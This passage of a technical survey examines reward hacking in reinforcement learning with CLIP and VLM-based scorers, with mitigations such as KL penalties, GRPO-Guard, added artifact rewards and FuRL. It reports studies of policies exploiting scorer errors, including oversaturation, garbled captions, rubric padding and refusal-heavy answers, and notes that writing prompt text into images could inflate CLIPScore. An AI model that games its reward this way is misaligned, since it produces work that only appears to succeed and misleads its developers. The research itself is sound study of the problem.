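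Oversaturated colours look more like the result of hard optimisation. People tend to like vivid pictures, so it is reasonable for a scorer trained on their choices to reward some colour, but training pushed saturation far beyond that of the images people had judged. Liang, Zhang and Yang provide some evidence that the damage depends mostly on how far training pushes the score. When they added a KL penalty, hacking appeared later, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar flaws when they reached the same reward.

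An example from image editing shows the same thing for CLIPScore. *FASTER* (2026) describes an attempt to add sunglasses to a picture by maximising CLIPScore. The score rose from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different form of guidance did add them, and that picture scored only 0.271. This is hard to explain by CLIPScore being insensitive to sunglasses, because the correct edit still scored higher than the original. One picture cannot show how often this happens.

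FLUX.1 Dev's losses on GenEval do not fit either description neatly. CLIPScore measures whether a picture matches its prompt, but too coarsely to rank pictures from a strong generator. The same rewards did much less harm once SLAS stopped magnifying small differences.

The captions became garbled only because two causes combined. CLIP never learned to judge grammar, but this did no harm while the captioner still wrote grammatical sentences. Long training then moved the captioner toward ungrammatical strings of words, which CLIP could not reliably mark down. Two different remedies worked because each addressed one of the causes. The grammar reward scored what CLIP could not judge, and RLCF kept the captioner from moving that far.

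## Do larger or newer scorers remove the problem?

Some of the failures described so far may reflect the limits of a model from 2021. The simulated robot learned to kneel only with the largest version of CLIP as its reward model, and larger reward models also did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments with language. Better scorers should end the problem if it comes from CLIP's own weaknesses, but will only delay it if every learned scorer has errors that training will exploit.

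### What CLIP fails to distinguish

CLIP compares a picture and a caption only through the cosine of their vectors, so both vectors must encode any detail the comparison depends on. As the garbled captions showed, CLIP's training did little to make the vectors encode more than which things are present.

The table gives one test for each of five weaknesses. The results for colour, position and fine detail come from *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026), those for counting from *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025), and those for negation from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025).

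| What CLIP has to notice | CLIP's success rate | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| which of two objects has which colour | at most 5.8% | 16.7% |
| that one object is under another, not on it | 22.3% | 50% |
| that a caption gives the wrong number | 66.5% | 50% |
| that something is absent | 3% | 25% |
| small differences between similar pictures | 8.1% | 16.7% |

The tests of colour and fine detail give the model two pictures and two captions, and it passes only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible orders of the scores meet this condition, so guessing passes one time in six. A model can do worse if it favours one caption whatever the picture shows. CLIP showed this bias in the position test, where it chose the right word 92.2% of the time when one object was on another but only 22.3% of the time when one was under the other, because it nearly always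 preferred "on".

Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP on negation by having it choose among four descriptions of a picture. It was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something in the picture, and 3% of the time when the correct description described something as missing. A robot that CLIP rewards for matching "a table with no cups" could therefore learn to put cups on the table.

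Counting is less of a problem, but the signal is still weak. On average, the true caption scored only 0.004 higher than one with the wrong number, compared with 0.037 higher than one with the wrong object. The figure for fine detail probably overstates the problem, because that test uses only pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically but people easily tell apart.

CLIP gives too much weight to text written in a picture. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP assigned "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. An image generator trained with CLIPScore as its reward could raise its score by writing the prompt into the picture.

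### Can one vector hold enough?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no amount of training can fix these weaknesses. The vector for a picture of two objects has to be close to the vectors of both objects and far from those of all others. The vector that does this best is the sum of the two, scaled to length one. Giving an object a colour adds a small step towards the vector for the colour word. A red car beside a black ball then has the vector

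$$v \;\propto\; a\,(v_{\text{car}} + v_{\text{ball}}) + p\,t_{\text{red}} + q\,t_{\text{black}}$$

and a black car beside a red ball has exactly the same one. Kang and colleagues derive similar contradictions for position and negation.

The argument assumes that CLIP finds the best vector, but CLIP only has to score the right objects above the wrong ones, and many other vectors achieve that. Suppose the four vectors in the sum are at right angles and each has length 1. We can add a component of size 0.2 that points one way for a red car and black ball, and the opposite way when the colours are swapped. The right objects still score above the wrong ones, and the cosine between a picture and the caption with swapped colours falls from 1 to 0.98. So a single vector can record which colour belongs to which object, but the difference in score is small. One encoder, DreamLIP, has partly learned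 to do this. It trained on detailed captions written by a generative model, and passed Delisle and Perona's colour test 18.6% of the time, slightly more often than guessing would.

Much of the information missing from CLIP's score is also present in the model before it compares the picture and text. Kang and colleagues kept a separate vector for each word of the caption and each patch of the picture, computed the cosine between every word and every patch, and trained a small network to score the resulting grid. This raised accuracy on a four-choice test of position from 30.5% to 63.7%. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) similarly traces CLIP's failure to match attributes with objects to the comparison between picture and text, rather than to either encoder.

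### Newer encoders

Delisle and Perona tested 22 models that compare one picture vector with one text vector, including the recent SigLIP-2 and MetaCLIP-2. The two pictures in each test pair differ in a single detail, such as a tin that is red in one and blue in the other, and on average only 8% of the pixels change. In many older tests, about 97% of the pixels differed, so a model could use other clues to match pictures and captions. A small version of the original CLIP passed 4.4% of the new tests, and the best SigLIP-2 passed 13.9%. Larger models and newer training helped, but no model reached the 16.7% expected from guessing.

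To pass these tests, a model must rank both captions of one picture and pictures for one prompt. A captioner's reward only has to do the first, and an image generator's reward only has to do the second. But the near-identical pictures in the tests are fairly similar to what a strong generator produces for a single prompt, the setting in which CLIP-based rewards did the most harm.

Newer encoders are not consistently better than CLIP. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing*, SigLIP scored the true caption higher than an altered one only 47% to 49% of the time, whether the alteration changed an object, a colour or a number. SigLIP-2 did better but still scored below CLIP. But in Delisle and Perona's tests, both SigLIP models beat CLIP.

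Alhamoud and colleagues found that larger CLIP models, SigLIP and the more recent AIMV2 did no better with negation. Training CLIP further on millions of synthetic captions with negations helped, but *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes the problem as unresolved. Medical versions of CLIP also struggle with negation. When the questions involved it, accuracy fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. This is a serious weakness in a scorer for medical reports, which often state what a scan does not show.

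### Reward models for generated images

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested the scorers that developers use to train image generators. They converted existing tests of visual understanding into pictures, each paired with one correct and one incorrect prompt. The scorer is right if it gives the correct prompt the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. Both prompts share the same picture, so a scorer cannot succeed by scoring attractive images higher.

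The table shows four of the eight tests, the average of all eight, and how often each scorer agreed with people's choices between generated pictures. In the word-order test, both prompts use the same words in a different order.

| Scorer | Word order (%) | Relations (%) | Position (%) | Counting (%) | Average of eight tests (%) | Human choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 68.2 | 57.1 |
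| PickScore | 54.6 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 76.5 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4 | 89.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 89.4 | 56.6 |

CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 scored close to chance on all four tests. Their averages are higher because they did well on other, easier tests, such as noticing that a prompt mentions an extra object. Training on human choices made PickScore and HPSv2 better than CLIP at predicting those choices, but no better at checking whether a picture matches its prompt.

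HPSv3 is a newer scorer, built by training the generative VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B on more than a million human choices. This training raised its agreement with people by 10 points but lowered its average on the tests by 13. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data. When people choose between two pictures, the pictures usually differ in both style and accuracy, so a scorer can learn to predict the choice from style alone. They also saw the effect in a generator trained on HPSv3, which produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when asked for a flat vector logo on a white one.

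Their remedy is to add training pairs that share a picture but have different prompts. We can split any score into a part $a(x)$ that depends only on the picture $x$ and a part $m(x, c)$ that also depends on the prompt $c$. For a correct prompt $c_1$ and an incorrect prompt $c_2$, the difference in score is

$$[a(x) + m(x, c_1)] - [a(x) + m(x, c_2)] = m(x, c_1) - m(x, c_2)$$

so the attractiveness of the picture cancels out, and the scorer can only learn from how well each prompt fits. About 24% of the training pairs were of this kind. The resulting scorer had only 2 billion parameters, but agreed with human choices 66.3% of the time, almost as often as HPSv3. When Su and colleagues used it to train two generators, these did better on GenEval, by 5.5% on average, than generators trained on other scorers. A better frozen scorer thus gave better results, at least over the 50 training iterations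 they report, during which quality was still rising.

### Generative VLM judges

Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best on the tests, although it was not trained as a scorer. A generative VLM processes the picture and the text together, so it does not have to compress the picture into one vector first. However, its answer must be converted to a number to serve as a reward.

One way is to use the probability of a particular word. Su and colleagues obtained the Qwen figures in the table from

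$$r(x, c) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid x,\ \text{“Is this a good image of: } c\text{?”})$$

This probability can separate two good pictures even if the model would answer "Yes" to both.

Developers can also ask for a grade, for example from 1 to 5. Grades are easy for people to check, but they are coarse. If every output in a GRPO group gets a 4, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

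A third option is to ask which of two outputs is better. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) does this for robots in two steps. It gives a VLM, such as Gemini or GPT-4 Vision, the task and two images of the scene, and asks for a written comparison of how well each achieves the goal. It then asks the VLM to turn that text into a preference. A separate reward model learns from many such preferences, and the robot trains on its scores. The standard formula for learning from preferences is

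$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A reward that is higher by 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, and one that is higher by 2 to winning 88%. In *RL-VLM-F*, the VLM stays frozen, but the reward model keeps learning as the robot produces new images. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) omits the reward model and trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences. The paper describes similarity-based rewards, such as CLIP's, as "often noisy and inconsistent".

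The order of the pictures can affect a comparison. In Delisle and Perona's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right picture 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second, so they asked every question twice, with the order reversed. Measured this way on 200 test pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, three times as many as the best encoder, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 12.0% and 13.0%. All three models now have successors, so these figures are a lower bound on what generative judges can do.

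Negation is hard for generative models too. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them and found that accuracy dropped substantially when a question contained a negation. As models grew, accuracy on these questions first fell and then rose, so a somewhat larger judge may be worse than a small one.

### A judge trained for robots

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a generative VLM specifically to grade robots. Most recordings of robots show successes, and a model cannot learn to recognise failure from successes alone, so the team created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video or cutting the video short. For example, they relabelled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. Adding robot runs that people had graded gave them 45,072 training examples, with grades from 1 (no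 success) to 5 (perfect).

On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger of the two RoboReward models, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.67 grades on average. The same model before this training was off by 0.89, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, by 0.91. Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three different rewards:

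| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| a person's verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the human reward's lead over RoboReward could be chance, but RoboReward's lead over Gemini is larger. Training also lasted only 6,000 steps, with up to 70 steps per attempt, so the policy may have made fewer than a hundred attempts. It had little opportunity to exploit a scorer compared with the kneeling robot, which trained for 10 million steps.

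In simulation, policies trained on a VLM's learned progress grades did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's own success signal. This is the nearest comparison with a hand-written reward, which the real-robot tests did not include. A VLM that had learned to answer only yes or no was a much worse reward. More accurate reward models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Raychev and colleagues found no such reliable link among judges of stories, but Lee and colleagues compared models ranging from untrained to fully trained, and differences that large make a link easier to detect.

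### Larger policies and stronger judges

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the policy instead of the scorer. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse dangerous ones. A crude reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A VLM with 235 billion parameters judged which answers were hacks.

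| Policy size | Hacks with the crude reward | Hacks with the better reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger policies showed less reward hacking, but even at 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with the crude reward made 54.9% of answers worse, compared with 26.4% with the better reward.

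A hack might be a fault of the original model that a noisy reward failed to correct. To check, Yao and colleagues looked only at answers that earned more reward than the original model's answer to the same question. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacks, and 60 of the 100 earned more than before. If the extra reward were unrelated to hacking, we would expect about 24 hacks among the 60. If there are 30, hacks gained reward more often than other answers did. Yao and colleagues found such an excess in several settings and conclude that training actively creates failures. Their measure shows that the extra reward went disproportionately to hacks, but it does not quite show that training created them, because it ignores whether the original answer was also a hack.

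Yao and colleagues also rewarded answers for citing evidence in the picture. Hacks rose from 25.5% to 27.7% when a keyword search checked the evidence, and fell from 10.0% to 8.5% when a VLM checked it. The first result comes from the safety questions and the second from questions about charts, so the comparison does not prove their claim that the checker's reliability decides the outcome. The same VLM also seems to have been both the checker in training and the final judge, which would make the second result look better than it is.

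*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test of stronger scorers, though only with text. The researchers, at Scale AI, trained a language model to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. The runs on each subject differed only in the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in both subjects.

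Every 25 steps, the team measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

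Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. This is the best evidence that scorers like CLIP are simply not good enough yet. The strong judge's errors persisted, but the policy did not increasingly exploit them.

But the strong judge did not make the answers better overall. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid. The policy had learned to write long answers that covered everything on the list.

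A more accurate judge would apply such a list more faithfully, but could not supply what the list leaves out. Accuracy still mattered, since training with the strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine. Image prompts are incomplete in the same way. A prompt for a handbag to the left of a toaster does not specify that the handbag should have a normal shape. Hong and colleagues found malformed objects with every scorer they tried, including a generative VLM judge.

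### An experiment to tell delay from cure

These studies don't show whether the strongest scorers are good enough or just fail later, because the runs that used them ended before any decline. An experiment could test this by training the same image generator against a series of frozen scorers, from a small CLIP to a large generative judge, and continuing well past the point where quality peaks. The true objective should be something a program can check exactly, such as the number and position of simple coloured shapes, so that no other model's errors affect the result.

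If Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits image generators, the answer depends on how its constant $\beta$ changes as scorers improve. With $\alpha = 1$, true quality peaks at a distance of about 10 from the starting policy when $\beta$ is 0.3, at 55 when it is 0.2, and at 8,100 when it is 0.1. If $\beta$ keeps falling as scorers improve, the decline will soon begin farther out than any practical training run goes, and the problem is only that today's scorers aren't good enough. If $\beta$ levels off at 0.2, true quality will start to decline at a distance of about 55 even with the best frozen scorer.

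A run that shows no decline might have trained too weakly to find the scorer's errors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge a known bias so that they can see when the policy starts to exploit it. The same could be done with a second copy of each image scorer, for example by making it slightly favour blue backgrounds. If the generator never learns to exploit that bias, the absence of a decline is little evidence that the original scorer lacks exploitable errors. Checks could follow the schedule in *Rubric Dropout*, where the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same outputs every 20 steps to count the criteria that only the training judge accepts.

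To test whether freezing the scorer causes a decline, the experiment also needs runs in which the scorer keeps learning from the generator's latest pictures. The frozen scorer should get the same total number of labels, all before training starts, so that the two scorers differ only in when they learn. If quality falls with the frozen scorer but not with the updated one, freezing caused the decline. People should also rate the pictures for overall quality. If these ratings fall in both runs while the shapes stay correct, the problem is what the reward measures, and a larger scorer that measures the same thing will not fix it.

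## Can a frozen scorer be made safe, or must it change during training?

A larger scorer may only postpone the decline in quality, so developers need other protection. They can keep the scorer frozen and limit how the policy responds to it, or they can update the scorer as the policy's outputs reveal the scorer's errors. Keeping it frozen takes less work but leaves the errors in place, while updating it can remove them, provided that the corrections come from another source.

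### What a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied one to an image generator. Because Flow-GRPO adds random noise at every step, each step draws the next image from a normal distribution. The trained and original generators have distributions of the same width, and the KL divergence depends only on the distance between their centres:

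$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the centres, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $\Delta t$ is the step length. Doubling the difference between the two generators quadruples the penalty.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty. They measured image quality with DeQA, a model they did not use in the training. The generator's DeQA score before this training was 4.07.

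| Reward | Reward score before training | Score without KL | Score with KL | DeQA without KL | DeQA with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Accuracy of text in the picture | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

PickScore is the only one of these rewards that is a version of CLIP. Training on it without the penalty did not lower image quality, but it made the generator produce nearly the same picture from different starting noise. The penalty preserved variety. A score computed on one picture at a time cannot detect a loss of variety.

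Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty does more than stop training early, because it reached the same reward with better pictures. Gao and colleagues had found the two much alike in language models, and Liang, Zhang and Yang saw similar flaws with and without a penalty once the reward was equal. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests why results differ. For any two pictures $A$ and $B$,

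$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(S(A) - S(B))/\beta}$$

A KL penalty gives much better protection to qualities that the scorer does not measure than to qualities that it scores wrongly. If two pictures have the same score, their relative probability stays as it was before training. GenEval does not score backgrounds, for example, so training on it with the penalty does not favour removing them. If the scorer gives a flawed picture 0.06 more than a clean one, however, a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.02$ lets training multiply the flawed picture's probability relative to the clean one by about 20.

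This does not fully explain the disagreement, since Liang, Zhang and Yang also trained on GenEval. The quality of the reference model may matter too, because staying close to a weak model offers less protection. Image generators normally use classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that a reference model without guidance can be so weak that a strong penalty pulls the policy towards poor pictures. Liang, Zhang and Yang trained without guidance, and their generator scored 0.20 on GenEval before training, compared with 0.63 for the same model in Liu and colleagues' tests.

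A penalty also slows learning. Liu and colleagues needed longer training to reach the same reward, and still saw hacking on some prompts. *Centered Reward Distillation* weakens the penalty for low-reward pictures, which need large corrections, and strengthens it for high-reward ones. *GARDO* (2025) applies the penalty only where the reward is most uncertain, and reports that penalising about 10% of the pictures was enough to prevent hacking. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), GARDO also rewards variety within each batch.

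When the policy has moved a set distance from the reference, GARDO makes the current policy the new reference. This keeps the penalty from halting progress, but it removes the limit on how far the policy can move in total. If the policy has already begun to exploit the scorer, the new reference includes the exploit.

### GRPO-Guard and the broken clip

GRPO's clipping is meant to limit $r$, the probability of a step under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For pictures with a positive advantage, the relevant limit is an upper one just above 1. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025; later published at CVPR 2026) found that this upper limit never took effect in Flow-GRPO.

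The cause is the normal distribution. If training moves the centre of a step by $\Delta\mu$, and $z$ is the random noise in that step, then up to the sign convention for $\Delta\mu$

$$\log r = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

The first term is always negative and the second averages zero, so any change to the generator pulls the typical $r$ below 1. Steps that led to high-scoring pictures then rarely reach the upper limit, so the limit barely restrains updates towards those pictures.

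GRPO-Guard removes the first term and multiplies the rest by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, which leaves $-\Delta\mu \cdot z$. This quantity is centred on zero and varies less between steps, so one limit can work for all steps. The method also reweights the steps so that none dominates the update. Gradient sizes differed by a factor of about 20 across steps before these changes and about 2.5 after.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues averaged three other scorers and set the result to 1.00 for the untrained generator.

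| Generator and reward | Reward, usual clipping | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, usual clipping | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard produced better pictures for about the same reward in all four cases, though in the first, quality still fell well below that of the generator before training. A KL penalty, which GRPO-Guard did not use, may be the stronger safeguard. When Liu and colleagues trained the same generator on GenEval with a KL penalty, its UnifiedReward rating rose from 3.33 to 3.51. With GRPO-Guard, the rating fell from 3.31 to 3.22, although the test prompts differed.

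GRPO-Guard changes how the policy responds to the score, not the score itself, as did the advantage shaping that worked for FLUX.1 Dev. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot remove reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

### Stopping in time

Early stopping can help when the scorer is weak. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to distinguish 13,000 pictures made by a stronger generator from FLUX.1 Dev's own, then froze it and trained FLUX on its scores. On UniGenBench, which tests how well pictures follow their prompts, FLUX scored 59.8 after 50 steps and 58.0 after 400. Simply imitating the 13,000 pictures gave 58.2, so only the short run improved on imitation.

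RLCF stops after three steps without checking any metric, then resets the model. That suits a classifier that needs an answer for one image, but a generator trained this way would lose everything it learned.

In longer training, someone has to notice when quality starts to fall, and a second automatic scorer may not show it. Wang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion on PickScore with the usual clipping. Their average of three other scorers, one of which was HPSv2, a version of CLIP like PickScore, rose from 1.00 to 1.16. Yet faces became nearly identical across pictures and bodies became distorted. Anyone waiting for that average to fall before stopping would have kept training.

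Human comparisons are a safer check, but detecting a small decline takes many of them. If people compare the current policy's pictures with an earlier checkpoint's, the standard error of the win rate after $n$ comparisons is about $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. Telling a 45% win rate from 50% takes about 400 comparisons, because the standard error is then 2.5 percentage points, half the gap. For captions, a few hundred pictures with human captions would allow a check with CIDEr.

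Even a perfect measure only shows when to stop training. It cannot provide the improvement that further training against a more accurate scorer would have brought.

### Several scorers with the same blind spots

Combining scorers helps if their errors differ. Suppose that $k$ scorers have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the errors of any two scorers have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has standard deviation

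$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging three equally noisy scorers with uncorrelated errors makes the standard deviation of the error 42% lower than for one scorer. If each pair of scorers has an error correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7%, and adding more scorers could not raise it above 11%.

Scorers built on CLIP are likely to have correlated errors. The aesthetic score depends only on CLIP's image vector, so two pictures with the same vector get the same score, however different they look. Training on human choices could make HPSv2 and PickScore sensitive to more differences between images, but it could also bias both towards vivid colours. RLCF's three weighted scorers were all CLIP models, so the small gain from combining them is weak evidence of what independent scorers could achieve.

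Averaging scorers with different backbones still cannot supply a judgment that none of them makes reliably. Hong and colleagues tested eight existing scorers on their 202 pairs of clean and malformed pictures, counting a tie as half right. The best, ImageReward, which builds on a different VLM called BLIP, reached 68% accuracy, and the worst, an image-quality model called MANIQA, reached 39%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because it can still recognise a bent tennis racket.

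Combining rewards works better when one scorer penalises flaws that another does not measure. When Liang, Zhang and Yang trained a generator on GenEval alone, its images lost their backgrounds, and adding a human-preference score restored richer scenes. The combined reward reduced and delayed reward hacking but did not end it, and they still recommend early stopping.

Combining the rewards also slowed progress on each one. With CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval weighted equally, the trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.924 on GenEval and 0.313 on HPSv2.1. After the same number of iterations, training on GenEval alone reached 0.976, and training on HPSv2.1 alone reached 0.364.

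### Adding a reward for a known failure

If existing scorers miss a particular fault, developers can add one that detects it, as the grammar reward did for captions. To detect malformed pictures, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from about 200 labelled images and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative VLM.

They kept the VLM's parameters fixed and optimised the question they asked it. The first version asked whether the image contained any artifacts that looked unrealistic. An automatic procedure then improved the wording:

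1. Ask the VLM about the labelled images and collect its mistakes.
2. Have a language model suggest why the question led to those mistakes and rewrite it.
3. Test the new questions on the labelled images, keep the best few and repeat.

The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the VLM to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

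$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

For example, if the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

ArtifactReward gave the clean picture the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs, tied on 2 and was wrong on 39, for an accuracy of 80%. Hong and colleagues then added it to HPS and trained both sizes of Janus-Pro. GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, rated the results:

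| Generator and reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
| Small model, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 |
| Large model, HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| Large model, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |

The added reward sharply raised realism in both models, taking the large model from below its untrained rating of 0.547 to well above it. Aesthetics fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour, but remained above the untrained models' ratings of 0.379 and 0.553. The added reward did not fully restore the large model's match to the prompt, which remained slightly below the untrained model's 0.434.

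This is a large improvement for 200 labels, and it did not require changing HPS. But someone first had to see the malformed objects and recognise them as a problem. ArtifactReward is also a fixed scorer, and it is wrong on about a fifth of the pairs, so extended training may produce artifacts that it misses.

### Correcting the reward with experience

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) updates the reward using the policy's attempts. The paper describes VLM rewards as "fuzzy", meaning that they capture the rough sense of a task but get details wrong. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to open a door. With help from a VLM reward, it learned to move its gripper to where the gripper would be after opening the door, without touching the handle.

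FuRL keeps the VLM frozen and adds a small network after each of the VLM's two encoders. The VLM reward is the cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs. The policy receives this reward, weighted by 0.05, plus a task reward of 1 when it completes the task.

The small networks learn by comparing images from successful and failed attempts. If $R_+$ is the VLM reward for an image from a success and $R_-$ that for an image from a failure, the loss is

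$$\max(0,\; R_- - R_+ + \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the required margin. Suppose the failure scores 0.28, the success 0.25, and the margin is 0.10. The loss is 0.13, and training reduces it by lowering the failure's score and raising the success's. The loss reaches zero when the success scores at least 0.10 higher. FuRL applies the same rule within successful attempts, where later images should score higher than earlier ones.

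If the arm finds a position that scores high but doesn't complete the task, FuRL can correct the exploit by treating that position as an example of failure, which lowers its reward.

If there are no successes to learn from at the start of training, FuRL ranks images by how close their vectors are to that of a picture of the goal. A second policy, trained only on the task reward, also takes turns with the first in controlling the arm, so that a misleading VLM reward cannot keep the arm stuck.

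Fu and colleagues tested this on ten robot-arm tasks, using LIV, a VLM designed for robots:

| Training | Average success over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 37% |
| VLM reward only, as in VLM-RM | 0% |
| Task reward and fixed LIV reward | 28% |
| The same, with the second policy taking turns | 54% |
| FuRL | 76% |

The fixed LIV reward did harm. FuRL gained 48 points over the version that used it, 22 from correcting the reward and 26 from the second policy. With CLIP instead of LIV, success rose from 38% to 70%, but there is no separate figure for the effect of correcting CLIP's reward.

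FuRL needs a reliable success signal, but many users turn to CLIP to avoid needing one. It also needs the arm to succeed occasionally. On two tasks that required grasping an object and then moving it, no method succeeded even once in the final evaluation. If the success signal is wrong, FuRL will train the VLM reward to reproduce the error.

### A scorer that learns from its own predictions

*Bidirectional Prototype-Reward co-Evolution for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, or BPRE, changes its reward without any outside signal. It classifies a stream of unlabelled images and keeps a prototype, a typical image vector, for each class. Its reward measures how much each new image should influence the prototypes:

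$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{sim}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{conf}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{div}}$$

The first term is the image's average cosine similarity to the prototypes. The second is higher when CLIP's prediction is more confident, and the third is higher when the image differs from recent ones. BPRE then updates the prototype $v_c$ of class $c$ with the vectors $f_i$ of images assigned to that class:

$$v_c \leftarrow 0.9\,v_c + 0.1 \sum_i w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/0.01}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/0.01}}$$

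Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences in reward, so an image whose reward is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. The new prototypes then change $R_{\text{sim}}$ for later images.

A confident mistake can reinforce itself. Suppose BPRE assigns a series of wolf images to "dog". Each update moves the dog prototype a tenth of the way towards them, and after seven updates they make up 52% of it. Later wolf images then resemble the prototype more closely and receive higher rewards. BPRE's rewards rose as it processed more images, but repeated mistakes of this kind would also raise them.

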